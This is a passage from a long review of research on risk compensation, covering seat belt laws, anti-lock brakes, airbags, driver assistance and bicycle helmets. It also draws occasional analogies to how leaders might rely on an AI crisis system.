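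Cohen and Einav looked for selective recruitment in their data and did not find it. If the most dangerous drivers are the last to buckle up, raising belt use from 80% to 90% should save more lives than raising it from 20% to 30%. They added terms to their equations that would have picked up this pattern, and the terms made almost no difference. This counts somewhat against Evans's explanation, though the test is indirect, since few states had reached 80% belt use by 1997.

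They attribute the gap to a mismatch in the official calculation. The government assumed that a 1% rise in belt use would cut deaths by 0.45%. It had derived that number from belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, which differs from belt use among drivers observed at junctions. Applying the number to observed belt use would exaggerate the benefit if the drivers who get into fatal crashes are slower than others to take up belts, which would be another case of selective recruitment.

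### Another 22 years of data

In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis of the laws, got nearly identical results, and extended the data to 2019. In the added years, 21 states switched from a secondary law to a primary one.

They also corrected for a possible flaw in the original method. When states pass laws at different times, the standard calculation sometimes compares states that are just getting a law with states that already have one. That comparison is misleading if the law's effect grows over the years. They used a newer method that compares each state only with states that never passed that type of law.

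Primary laws cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, regardless of the method used to estimate the effect. Secondary laws had a smaller effect, which disappeared in some versions of the analysis. In the main results, none of the laws had a significant effect on deaths among non-occupants.

Drivers may start taking more risks only once they are used to wearing a belt, in which case the benefit of a law should fade. Using the standard method, Anderson and colleagues found that occupant deaths were about 5% lower in the year a primary law took effect and almost 9% lower after four years or more. The newer method showed a similar increase in the benefit. There is no sign that drivers gradually offset the benefit by taking more risks, though better compliance or enforcement could have hidden some compensation.

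Some results in the appendix differ from the main estimates, which give Wyoming and California equal weight. When Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, upgrades from a secondary to a primary law were associated with a significant rise in non-occupant deaths in three of four versions. They call this consistent with risk compensation.

Two of those three versions are the same estimate, a rise of about 14% in the years up to 1997, with the margin of error calculated in two ways. That estimate rests on only six upgrades, by five states and the District of Columbia, and three of those came in the last months of 1997. California, which upgraded in 1993, must dominate any average weighted by population. With data up to 2019, which include many more upgrades, the standard method shows almost no rise, while the newer method still shows a significant rise of about 9%.

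This is the best evidence for compensation in the recent work on belts. In the versions where non-occupant deaths rose, the upgrades also brought no significant fall in occupant deaths, as we would expect if riskier driving offset the protection from belts. But it would be odd for drivers to respond strongly to an upgrade and hardly at all to a state's first belt law, which also got many people to wear belts. Some other change on Californian roads in the 1990s is at least as likely an explanation.

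### Watching drivers instead of counting deaths

Several researchers measured driving directly. One team observed drivers in Newfoundland before and after the province's seat belt law took effect, and used Nova Scotia as a comparison. Newfoundland drivers did not go faster, follow more closely, turn across smaller gaps in traffic or respond differently to yellow lights after the law took effect.

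In England, drivers took sharp bends significantly more slowly eight or nine months after the belt law came into force than a year earlier. On straight two-lane roads, women drove faster after the law, but men's speed did not change. The researchers made so many comparisons that a result for one sex on one type of road could easily be due to chance.

These studies have a weakness that favours sceptics of risk compensation. A belt law gives only drivers who did not already wear belts a reason to drive differently. If the law makes 20% of drivers start wearing belts, and each of them speeds up by 5%, the average speed on the road rises by just 1%, which roadside observers could easily miss.

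An experiment can avoid this by comparing how people who don't normally wear seat belts drive with and without one. In a test-track study Evans describes, drivers who switched from unbelted to belted did not systematically change their speed, and neither did those who switched the other way. This comparison is cleaner than the roadside surveys, but a closed track has no pedestrians or oncoming lorries, and drivers who don't feel in danger have little reason to respond to protection.

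### Crashes that never happened

This last objection is part of a broader criticism by Maheshri and Winston. They argue that most research on car safety, including the research behind most beliefs about seat belts, uses methods that cannot detect risk compensation. Crash tests and closed courses remove the real danger that drivers weigh against speed. Police records contain only crashes, so they leave out every trip on which a driver avoided one.

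Police records contain only what happened after each crash began, so they would overstate the benefit of seat belts if belts made drivers less careful. Suppose an unbelted driver has a 10% chance of crashing over some period, and 2% of crashes are fatal, so his risk of dying is 0.2%. He puts on a belt, which halves his chance of dying in a crash to 1%, but he then drives less carefully and his chance of crashing rises to 12%. His overall risk falls by 40%, to 0.12%, but police records would show a fall of 50%.

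In 1986, Evans introduced a widely used method that compares belted and unbelted people in the same car, so that both have been through the same crash. He found that belts cut deaths by 42%. Maheshri and Winston reply that this comparison cannot show whether the belt made the crash more likely. They add that people who ride together but differ in their belt habits are an unusual group.

They accept the studies of state laws, including Cohen and Einav's work and the reassessment by Anderson and colleagues, because a state's death toll reflects all of its drivers, including those who never crashed. Such studies can show that a law saved lives, but they can't easily show whether it changed the behaviour of particular groups, such as teenagers or poor drivers.

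Maheshri and Winston compare estimates of 40 to 60% from crash tests and police records with estimates of 4 to 9% from state laws, and wrongly treat the difference as proof that the higher estimates are badly inflated. They acknowledge that the studies measure different things but underrate how much this matters. The higher estimates are for the effect of wearing a belt, while the lower ones are for the effect of passing a law, which doesn't change most people's habits.

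A fairer comparison accounts for how much the laws raised belt use. Cohen and Einav found that a primary law raises it by about 22 percentage points. If use rises from 30% to 52%, a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45%, and nobody drives differently, occupant deaths should fall by about 11%. Anderson and colleagues measured a fall of 5 to 9%. The shortfall is between a fifth and a little over half of the expected benefit, far smaller than the contrast between 45% and 5% suggests. Selective recruitment would explain some of it, as would the inclusion in the death figures of people in the back seat, whom many of the laws did not cover.

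Maheshri and Winston offer one more piece of evidence, which they call circumstantial. Belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, yet road deaths fell by only about 2%. They say it is hard to think of other changes that could have hidden a large benefit. One obvious candidate is that Americans drive more than they used to, because the 2% appears to be a fall in the number of deaths, not in deaths per mile. LibreTexts gives almost the same death toll for 1994 and 2018, although the rate per mile had dropped by about 30% by 2017. Another obvious candidate is phones, which LibreTexts mentions as a suspected cause of recent deaths.

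Maheshri and Winston's argument undermines less of the earlier evidence than they suggest. Researchers can't use police records to tell whether belted drivers crash more, but they can still use them to estimate the engineering effect, which they need to calculate any offset. The roadside studies also remain fairly good evidence, because they recorded ordinary drivers in real traffic, nearly all of whom did not crash. They would miss someone who feels safe enough in a belt to set out in a snowstorm, which is one of Maheshri and Winston's examples. The test-track result loses most of its value as evidence.

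Maheshri and Winston list Peltzman's study with the state-law studies they trust because it also uses total deaths. But it compares the country before and after regulation, with no group of states without the rules to show what would have happened anyway. None of the studies with such a group supports his conclusion that belts or other safety rules saved no lives on balance. Their results are consistent with an offset of anywhere from zero to about half. I would guess it is in the lower part of that range, because the main estimates show no clear rise in deaths outside the car.

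Seat belts only reduce the harm from a crash. They are therefore a mildly reassuring precedent for an AI crisis system that limits the harm after something goes wrong, but a poor guide to one that helps leaders prevent it.

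## Did anti-lock brakes and driver assistance change how people drive?

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning when the driver brakes hard. Without them, the wheels can lock and slide, and a driver can't steer when the front wheels are sliding. Anti-lock brakes let him steer around an obstacle while braking, which helps most on wet or icy roads. Unlike a seat belt, they improve how the car handles, and the driver can use that improvement to go faster.

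Anti-lock brakes can change how someone drives even if he doesn't know the car has them. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans describes a driver who makes an emergency stop on snow. If the car doesn't have anti-lock brakes, he may skid, and he will approach the next snowy road more cautiously. If it does, he is more likely to stay in control, so he learns that his speed was fine and may go slightly faster next time.

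Evans, who worked for General Motors, asked a few hundred people at his talks and among his acquaintances whether anti-lock brakes had changed their driving. Nobody was confident of ever having driven slower because of them, and many were sure they sometimes drove faster. Evans had driven faster himself, on slush, with oncoming traffic on one side and a deep ditch on the other. He had also heard drivers say they would have stayed at home without the brakes. But people who attend technical talks about cars are hardly typical drivers, and anecdotes can't show how much faster anyone went.

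### The Munich taxis

The cleanest test took place in Munich in the 1980s, before anti-lock brakes were widespread. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) tested Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which predicted that drivers would cancel the benefit of the brakes. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs that were identical except that only some had anti-lock brakes. Cautious drivers therefore could not choose the safer cabs, as they can in most other studies of car safety.

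They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. According to Vrolix, the cabs with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Another year of records from the same company again showed no difference in the number or severity of accidents. In that year, the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

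In 1985 and 1986 the researchers observed the drivers' behaviour. Damn Interesting's *The Balance of Risk* adds that the observers did not know which brakes each cab had, so their expectations could not bias what they recorded. Drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, took bends more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. They also braked very hard more often and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision.

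The Munich study is some of the strongest evidence that drivers respond to a safety device, because it combines random assignment with direct observation of driving, but it is much weaker evidence that the response cancelled the benefit. Evans points out that the two groups had different types of crashes, and that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they seemed to prevent. That would mean the brakes reduced harm overall, but the follow-up year does not support this, because it showed no difference in severity. Evans also estimates from later American data that the brakes cut crashes by about 2%, an effect too small for the Munich study to detect.

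Taxi drivers are also unusually likely to compensate. They drive all day, so they soon learn what the brakes can do, and a faster trip leaves time for another fare. A private motorist who brakes hard twice a year has far fewer chances to learn and less to gain from driving faster.

### Following more closely

A Norwegian study found a similar response. In 1997 Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis travelling between Oslo and its airport and gave the drivers questionnaires. Vrolix reports that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, against 2.8 seconds for taxis without them, a difference of 15 metres at 90 kilometres an hour. Drivers need much of the following gap to react, and better brakes don't make them react faster.

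The study covered 213 taxis, but traffic limited their speeds too much to show whether the brakes made anyone drive faster. It also compared cabs already in service, so drivers who preferred newer cars may have followed more closely regardless of their brakes. The Munich result makes that explanation less likely, because drivers there still behaved differently under random assignment.

A Canadian experiment with 81 people tested whether experience with anti-lock brakes affects how people drive. Those who had been able to feel the extra control drove faster round a curve, accelerated harder and pressed the brake pedal harder than the others. Pressing hard is the correct way to use anti-lock brakes in an emergency, so only the first two changes suggest greater risk-taking.

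Evans looked for the same effect in Oregon's records of traffic convictions. Owners of cars with anti-lock brakes had 18% more speeding convictions, relative to their other convictions, than owners of the same models without them. He warned against making much of this, because some drivers had probably committed the offences in other cars. The cars with anti-lock brakes were also a year newer, and drivers of newer cars may tend to drive faster.

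### Fewer collisions, more cars leaving the road

If drivers offset the benefit of anti-lock brakes by taking more risks, crash records should show no benefit. Evans compared 1992 versions of seven General Motors models, which had anti-lock brakes as standard, with the 1991 versions, which did not. He used police records from five American states and corrected for other differences between the two model years.

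| Type of crash | Change with anti-lock brakes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash on a wet road | down 10% | 3 points |
| Running into the car ahead on a wet road | down 32% | 8 points |
| Another car running into the back of this one on a wet road | up 30% | 14 points |
| Hitting a pedestrian | down 22% | 11 points |
| Rolling over | up 39% | 16 points |

Most of these figures compare one type of crash with another. In Texas, cars with anti-lock brakes had 15.7% of their crashes on wet roads, compared with 20.0% for cars without them. But a lower share on wet roads could mean fewer crashes on wet roads or more on dry ones. Evans assumed the brakes made no difference on dry roads. About a fifth of crashes happen on wet roads, so a 10% reduction there would cut the total by about 2%.

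A very small increase in risk would cancel such a small benefit. If drivers with anti-lock brakes also became about 2% more likely to crash on every road, wet or dry, their total number of crashes would return to its original level, and comparing wet and dry crashes would not reveal the increase. Evans thought slightly faster driving might have raised the risk on dry roads by about 1%, but that this would be extremely difficult to check.

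A 2004 study of Australian data found a similar mixture of gains and losses. Cars with anti-lock brakes had about 18% fewer crashes with other vehicles but were about 36% more likely to run off the road. Vrolix reports that the overall crash risk did not change. This could reflect perfect risk homeostasis, or the brakes could have prevented some crashes and caused others without drivers taking more risks.

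Rear-end collisions probably rose because cars with anti-lock brakes can stop in a shorter distance, which gives the driver behind less room, especially if his own car has ordinary brakes. The driver in front can therefore be more likely to be hit from behind even when driving carefully.

Steering could explain many of the crashes off the road. If a driver panics and swerves with locked wheels, the car slides more or less straight ahead. With anti-lock brakes, it follows the steering and may end up in a ditch. Evans gives the example of a speeding car that skids into a tree and stops. With anti-lock brakes, the driver might miss the tree, continue across rough ground and roll over. The rise in these crashes led NHTSA, the American road safety agency, to start a research programme on how drivers behave when they try to avoid a crash.

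Some crashes may also have happened because drivers pumped the brakes. Many had learned to do this with ordinary brakes on slippery roads, and pumping interferes with anti-lock brakes. But most drivers can't have been pumping, because anti-lock brakes should then have been little help in stopping behind another car, and Evans found that they cut collisions with the car ahead on wet roads by about a third.

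The pattern of deaths also fits poorly with a simple Peltzman effect. Farmer and colleagues (1997), whose work Vrolix reviews, found that cars with anti-lock brakes were involved in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, but deaths among the cars' own occupants rose by 24%. Peltzman reported the opposite shift. Faster driving could still have caused some of the crashes off the road, since the risk of rolling over depends heavily on speed.

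Early studies by Hertz and colleagues found that cars with anti-lock brakes had more single-vehicle crashes of several kinds, but by 2000 only the increase in rollovers was still statistically significant. Drivers may have learned to steer better with the brakes. If growing trust in the brakes had been making drivers bolder, the increases should have lasted or grown. But the later study also included cars whose owners had chosen the brakes as an option, and those owners may have been more careful.

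The evidence of bolder driving is slightly better on dry roads. Cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to run into a moving car ahead, and steering can't easily explain the increase. But the standard error was 15 points, so the result could be due to chance. Vrolix calls the result more convincing evidence of compensation, while Evans, who produced it, says only that the data suggest an increase.

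The net benefit looks much larger for motorcycles. In 2010 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that motorcycles with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash than models without them. A locked wheel can throw a rider to the ground, so the brakes' direct effect should be greater than in a car. But riders who pay extra for the brakes may be more cautious, which would exaggerate the benefit.

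### Airbags and the people who buy them

Some early evidence suggested that people drove less carefully in cars with airbags, even though airbags, like seat belts, only soften a crash and so should affect driving less than brakes do. Hoffer and Millner (1992) studied insurance claims for 21 models that had just gained a driver's airbag and found that, compared with other cars, injury claims became more frequent for 16 of them and crash-damage claims for 18. In 1995, they and Peterson also examined fatal crashes in Virginia and concluded that people drove cars with airbags more aggressively.

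The drivers had chosen their cars, though, and someone who knows he drives dangerously has a good reason to want an airbag. In 2003, Hoffer returned to the question with another colleague, Harless. Their study attributed the earlier results to the kind of people who bought the cars, and found no evidence that airbags had changed how anyone drove (as recounted by Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023, in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*).

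Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied airbags and anti-lock brakes and concluded that drivers compensated by taking more risks. They found that riskier driving appeared to have offset the initial benefit of airbags. The evidence on airbags remains divided, and without random assignment it is hard to tell whether a driver became reckless or already was.

### Speeding tickets in Israel

Vertlib and colleagues studied three warning systems found in newer cars in Israel, which alert a driver who drifts out of the lane, gets too close to the car ahead or comes near a pedestrian or cyclist. They matched police records of all speeding tickets in 2018 with the 2.6 million cars on the road, grouped into 6,318 models.

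Models with a warning system had about 11 to 14% more speeding tickets than other models, after adjustment for the number of cars, distance travelled and broad type of car. The researchers used parking tickets as a sign of how willing a model's drivers were to break rules. The link between warning systems and speeding disappeared for models with no parking tickets and grew stronger as parking tickets increased. At the average of 12 parking tickets per model, lane warnings were associated with about 5% more speeding tickets.

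Vertlib and colleagues conclude that safety systems make drivers who already break rules even more likely to speed. This is plausible, because danger may restrain those drivers more than the law does. But the records cover car models rather than individual drivers, so they can't show that the drivers who parked illegally were the ones who sped. The analysis also did not adjust for a car's age or engine power. Cars with warning systems were probably newer and may have been faster, and buyers who like speed may have chosen them for that reason, a selection problem that the study's large size doesn't solve.

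### Taking more risk and paying less attention

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at the speed the driver chooses and slows it to keep a set time gap from the vehicle ahead. In a trial on a major highway in 1995, Ward and colleagues found that drivers set higher speeds with a prototype than they drove without it, and followed more closely. Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis (1998) found the same in a simulator, among both fast and slow drivers. The drivers used the system to travel faster, which is ordinary risk compensation.

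In another simulator study, Stanton and colleagues (1997) found no change in speed or following distance, but when the system failed, four of the twelve drivers hit the vehicle ahead. These drivers had not chosen to drive more dangerously in any way the researchers could measure, but they had stopped watching closely enough to take over in time.

Trusting a system can lead to both risk compensation and lapsed attention, but they are different responses. A driver who speeds up is giving up some safety to save time, whereas a driver whose attention lapses may want the same amount of risk as before and may not notice that he has taken on more. Watching a system that almost never fails is dull, and even very cautious people find it difficult. Lapses in attention can't be detected by measuring speed alone, or distinguished from risk compensation by counting only crashes.

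Warnings about a system's limits should work better against compensation than against lapses in attention. A driver who knows that his cruise control can't detect stopped traffic has a reason to drive more slowly, but the knowledge won't keep him alert for an hour. In a 1995 simulator study, Nilsson told drivers about this limit, but they still reacted too late and hit the stopped traffic more often than drivers without the system.

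Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) measured attention more directly by having 18 people on a test track press the brake when they saw the brake lights of the car ahead. With adaptive cruise control, they reacted more slowly and responded within a safe time about a third less often. The effect was strongest among people who enjoyed thrills. These people might also be the most likely to take extra risks, so reduced attention and extra risk-taking may often occur in the same driver.

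Risk compensation and inattention are not perfectly distinct. Aschenbrenner and Biehl counted inattention that comes from feeling safer as one of six ways the Munich drivers compensated. Paying attention also takes effort, so an economist could say that a driver who decides to look at his phone because the car is steering itself is trading safety for comfort. That description fits badly for a driver who is trying to watch the road and drifts off.

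News reports often confuse inattention with wanting to take more risk. Streetsblog's *Study* (2020) has a headline about drivers becoming "more reckless" with automated technology. In the research it describes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT used cameras to follow drivers who had been given cars with advanced assistance. As the drivers became comfortable with the systems, they showed signs of disengaging from driving. That is evidence of a dangerous lapse in attention, but it doesn't show that they wanted to take more risk.

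Studies that film drivers may even understate how inattentive drivers in general are. Maheshri and Winston object that people drive differently when they know they are being filmed, and that those who agree to constant filming are unlikely to be the most dangerous drivers.

The same distinction applies to a government with an AI crisis system. A leader who threatens a rival because he trusts the system to prevent a war is compensating. If he makes no more threats than before but his staff stop checking the system's assessments, he is not compensating, but a mistake by the system could still lead to war. Evidence that people rely too much on automation therefore supports the fear of accidental war more directly than the fear of bolder leaders.

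### What happened to crashes

The best recent evidence on the overall effect of driver assistance comes from Texas. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026), in *AI at the Wheel*, combined police accident reports with data on every car registered there from 2010 to 2018, including cars that never crashed. They studied systems including automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, and lane and blind-spot warnings.

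The study compared versions of the same model that gained driver assistance systems at different times. The most expensive version of the Acura MDX, for instance, had them from the 2015 model year and the middle version from 2018, while the cheapest did not get them during the study. Cars with the systems available had 14% fewer single-vehicle accidents and 11% fewer accidents involving other vehicles. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. The estimated change in fatal accidents involving several vehicles was close to zero, with a margin of error from a 22% fall to a 28% rise.

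These are net effects, so they already include any change in how people drove. The size of any offset is unknown, because nobody has a reliable figure for how much the systems would have reduced accidents in the same cars if driving had stayed the same. But if drivers did become bolder or less attentive, the change did not come close to cancelling the benefit for most types of accident.

Selection is still a concern, since careful drivers might buy the more expensive version for its safety features. Maheshri and colleagues obtained details such as income and household size for more than 200,000 owners, and found no sign that the systems had changed who bought these versions. They also found that the benefit did not vary systematically with road type, weather or crash speed. Buyers choose an expensive version for many reasons, including comfort and looks, so this comparison is more convincing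 than one between completely different cars.

The study is less informative about extra trips because its estimates of the distance people drove were too imprecise to rule out an increase of several percent. In an earlier study that Vertlib and colleagues cite, older drivers spent many more hours on the road after they got an assistance system with a collision warning. They may have taken more risk in total while gaining the freedom to get about, which they valued. If Texans did drive more, the systems reduced accidents despite the extra distance.

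The fall in accidents is also compatible with the lapses in the simulator studies. Automatic emergency braking works even when drivers are looking elsewhere, and a lane warning can wake drowsy drivers before they leave the road. But adaptive cruise control can make drivers less attentive even though they must still deal with whatever it can't detect. The Texas estimates combine all these systems, so a large benefit from one could hide harm from another.

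Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports growing evidence that these technologies prevent crashes, and cites an official estimate that American road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025. That fall alone doesn't show what effect the technology had, since drivers, roads and policing may also have changed. The federal government now requires all new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking by autumn 2029. After that, new-car buyers will no longer choose whether to have it, but its effect may be harder to measure because researchers will have no new cars without it for comparison.

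## Do helmets and masks make people less careful?

Because a helmet is easy to put on and take off, researchers can compare the same cyclist with and without one, or randomly assign who wears one. Both are much harder to do with a car's brakes. A helmet protects cyclists only when they crash, so if they respond to safety equipment as drivers do, a helmet should change their behavior less than equipment that helps them avoid crashing.

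Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty (2023), in *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, reviewed analyses that pool earlier research. One analysis of 40 studies found that helmets cut the odds of a head injury by about half and of a serious head injury by 69%. Such studies can't show whether people in helmets crash more often, so these figures estimate only how well a helmet protects someone in a crash. A cyclist would have to crash roughly three times as often to cancel the cut in serious head injuries. But a much smaller increase in crashes could still do harm, because helmets don't protect arms and legs.

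### A helmet at a computer

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether a helmet makes people bolder even when it can't protect them and they aren't thinking of it as protection. They told 80 people they were in an eye-tracking study. The tracker came with two standard mounts, a bicycle helmet and a baseball cap, and they randomly assigned each person one of them. They faked the calibration and did no eye tracking.

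The participants then inflated balloons on a screen. Each press of a button added imaginary money, which they could bank at any time. The balloon could burst at any point up to the 128th press, and if it did, they lost the money for that round. Counting only balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets pressed 40 times on average and people in caps 31 times. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire measuring their desire for thrills and new experiences, averaging 23.2 out of 40 against 18.8. Anxiety did not differ between the groups. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought ideas of safety to mind, and that this made people more willing to take risks of any kind.

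Taking more risk was a good strategy in this game. Someone who always stops at 40 presses earns about 17% more on average than someone who always stops at 31, despite bursting 31% of the balloons instead of 24%. The best stopping point is 64, so both groups were too cautious, but the people in helmets came closer to it.

The evidence for this result is thin, and the result conflicts with the first of Hedlund's conditions, that people don't compensate for protection they haven't noticed. If the result were right, the worry about leaders would be broader, since an AI crisis system built for one kind of danger might make a leader bolder in a quite different one.

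The experimenters in Gamble and Walker's study knew its purpose and fitted each person's helmet or cap themselves. Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, argue that the experimenters could have unintentionally passed on their expectations, and that such effects can be larger than the differences Gamble and Walker found. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the influence comes after people are assigned to a group. Gamble and Walker also don't explain where the participants came from. If they were students at the University of Bath, they may have known about Walker's well-publicised research on helmets and guessed what he hoped to find. It is also odd that the larger difference appeared on the questionnaire, which is supposed to measure a lasting personality trait.

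Radun and Lajunen admit that nobody can tell whether the experimenters influenced the participants. Gamble and Walker don't seem to have published a reply.

In *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat the result with 40 people while recording their brain activity. Half wore a helmet with a fake eye tracker on top of the electrodes, and the other half had the tracker on a table in front of them. The study also used a different gamble, in which people chose 240 times between a risky option that paid either 11 cents or nothing and a safer one that paid, for example, 5 or 6 cents. Every option paid 5.5 cents on average, and people kept what they won.

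The helmet group didn't take more risk in general. Their thrill-seeking scores were almost the same as the other group's (22.5 against 22.1), and they didn't report feeling safer. But they paid less attention to the alternative. People without helmets avoided the gamble when the alternative was very safe, while people with helmets took it about half the time regardless. When the alternative was 5 or 6 cents, the helmet group gambled 49% of the time and the others 26%. The helmet group also had weaker brain waves of a type researchers associate with control over one's own decisions.

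Schmidt and colleagues conclude that a helmet reduces this control and makes people indifferent to risk. A more mundane explanation is that wearing a helmet over electrodes and a plastic shower cap distracts people, and distracted people choose more or less at random, which would also produce a rate of about half. Schmidt and colleagues reject this because the helmet group rated the safest option as less pleasant than the other group did. But that was the only significant difference among 18 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The strength of a person's brain waves also didn't predict how often they gambled.

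The change of game also makes this a poor test of the original finding. In the balloon game, people could expect to earn more by continuing to inflate the balloon, but in this game the risky option paid no better than the safe one. Anyone who takes risks only for gain therefore had no reason to behave differently in a helmet. No one seems to have directly repeated the balloon experiment since, so the claim that helmets make people bolder in general rests on one small study with a serious flaw.

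### Downhill with and without a helmet

Riding speed is a more natural test. Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, asked 35 cyclists in Oslo to ride 400 metres downhill, once with a helmet and once without. Those who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without one and said the ride felt riskier. Among the others, neither speed nor sense of risk changed. Fyhri and Phillips found much the same in 2013 with 27 cyclists, who all steered with one hand to make any difference easier to detect.

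People who take up helmets may gradually learn to trust them and ride faster, which would explain why they slowed down without the helmet in the experiment. Or they may feel uneasy without something they are used to, which would slow them down even if the helmet had never made them faster.

Fyhri, Sundfør and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these explanations with 31 people who didn't usually wear helmets. Each person cycled down a 2.4-kilometre hill with and without a helmet, then spent an hour and a half to two hours getting used to the helmet on a set route before repeating both descents. If they had started to rely on the helmet, they should now have ridden more slowly without it, but their average speeds with and without it differed by only about 0.3 kilometres an hour. The margin of error allows for a difference of 1.5 at most. Fyhri and colleagues concluded that helmets are unlikely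 to make people take more risk.

Two hours is a short time to learn to trust a helmet, which does nothing noticeable until the rider falls. Weber, Sundfør and Fyhri (2017) pointed out that properly testing long-term effects would require people to wear a helmet for several weeks.

In one study, people appeared to speed up after they started wearing helmets. Messiah, Constant and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Compensation*, gave free helmets to some of 587 people in Bordeaux, then filmed the whole group riding borrowed bicycles. Men rode at 19.2 kilometres an hour with a helmet and 16.8 without, while women's speeds were almost the same either way.

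But nobody had measured how fast these men rode before they had helmets. In *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (2018), Radun, Radun and colleagues note that men wore helmets in only 5% of the recordings. A man might ride slowly to work without a helmet to avoid arriving sweaty, and wear one for a long, fast ride at the weekend, in which case he would be wearing the helmet because he planned to ride fast. Fifteen of the 20 publications that cited the Bordeaux study treated it as evidence of risk compensation, and Radun and Lajunen admit that one of their own reports made the same mistake.

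German data support the idea that people decide whether to wear a helmet based on the trip. In *Risk compensation?*, Schleinitz and colleagues (2018) recorded people's everyday cycling and found no link between helmet use and speed after accounting for trip length. They suggest that people who expect to ride fast wear a helmet because they know that riding fast is more dangerous.

### Eighteen studies against two

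*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, a literature review by Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), found 23 studies with original data. It classified 18 as giving no support to risk compensation, three as mixed and two as supportive. Both supportive studies came from Walker's laboratory. One was the balloon experiment. The other, *Drivers overtaking bicyclists*, measured how closely cars passed Walker, which has no bearing on how carefully cyclists ride.

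Most of the 18 studies that found no compensation could hardly have detected it, so the count of 18 to two is weaker evidence than it looks. As a rough guide to quality, Esmaeilikia and colleagues ranked the studies by their method of collecting data, with eight surveys at the bottom, eight studies of crash records in the middle and seven experiments at the top. They also noted whether each study looked at actual cycling and whether it measured a change in the same people's behaviour.

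The surveys and crash records mostly compare people who wear helmets with people who don't. In a survey of 112,843 schoolchildren, those who cycled without helmets scored about 30% higher on a scale that covered smoking, drinking, bullying and skipping school. A German study of crashes found that cyclists without helmets were more than twice as likely to be drunk. These studies show a selection effect, in which careful people are more likely to wear helmets. A careful person could become a little bolder in a helmet and still ride more safely than the average cyclist without one. Esmaeilikia and colleagues acknowledge that most of the studies didn't measure risk compensation directly, but still count them as evidence against it.

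Vertlib and colleagues mention a more recent survey that points the other way, in which cyclists who always wore a helmet reported getting into risky situations more often than those who never did. It is no better as evidence of cause and effect.

Only three of the 23 studies, the Norwegian speed experiments, measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet. Esmaeilikia and colleagues rate these as the best studies and count them all as evidence against risk compensation, but the Norwegian researchers thought the first two supported it.

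The disagreement is about logic. The habitual wearers had slowed down after taking a helmet off, whereas Esmaeilikia and colleagues define risk compensation as taking more risk after putting one on. They argue that inferring risk compensation from the slowing is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it must have rained because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet.

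They are right that the experiments don't prove risk compensation, since unease at a missing helmet would have the same effect. But the results are still some evidence for it. If people ride faster because a helmet makes them feel safe, habitual wearers should slow down and feel less safe without one, and they did. It would have been fairer to count the two experiments as weak support or mixed evidence than to exclude them. The exclusion makes more sense for the narrower question of helmet laws, because a law puts helmets on people who don't already wear them, and such people didn't speed up in the experiments.

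Radun was one of the two people who graded the studies, and he had also co-written the critique of the two that supported risk compensation. The grades may still be right, and the review gives its reasons for each study. But where a grade depended on judgement, as with the Norwegian experiments, it went against risk compensation.

Some of the most useful evidence on helmet laws is in a report that the review left out because it was not peer-reviewed. When the Australian state of New South Wales made helmets compulsory, the share of cyclists aged 16 or over who wore them rose from 25% in 1990 to 77% in 1991. Observers found that cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often than before. If the law had made half of all cyclists noticeably bolder, the observers should have seen some sign of it. But the most reckless riders may have given up cycling rather than wear a helmet, and those who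 obeyed traffic rules may still have taken other risks, such as riding too fast.

### Drivers who see a helmet

Other people on the road can see a helmet and may respond to it, much as a rival government might respond to an AI crisis system it knows about. Walker cycled through Salisbury and Bristol in England, with and without a helmet, using a hidden sensor to measure how close vehicles came. They passed about 8.5 centimetres closer on average when he wore the helmet. Drivers left more room when he wore a long wig that made him look like a woman from behind.

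This differs from ordinary risk compensation because the helmet doesn't protect the driver. The driver steers a little less and the cyclist bears the risk, which is closer to moral hazard. The driver may not be thinking about protection. Some drivers believe that cyclists in helmets behave more predictably, and a predictable cyclist needs less room. The wig also changed how drivers behaved, though it gave no protection, so they seem to respond to their general impression of the rider.

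Randy Swart, the founder of a helmet safety institute, objected in Scientific American's *Strange but True* that the cars had left plenty of room anyway, mostly well over three feet. Olivier and Walter (2013) took up the same point in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysing Walker's 2,355 recorded passes and counting a pass as close only if the vehicle came within one metre. By that standard, 5.2% of passes were close when Walker wore a helmet and 4.1% when he didn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, either before or after they adjusted for vehicle size, city and Walker's distance from the kerb. Olivier later settled disagreements between the two graders of the 2019 review.

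They concluded that helmets are not associated with close passing, but they also confirmed that drivers passed an average of 5.8 centimetres closer to helmeted cyclists after the same adjustments.

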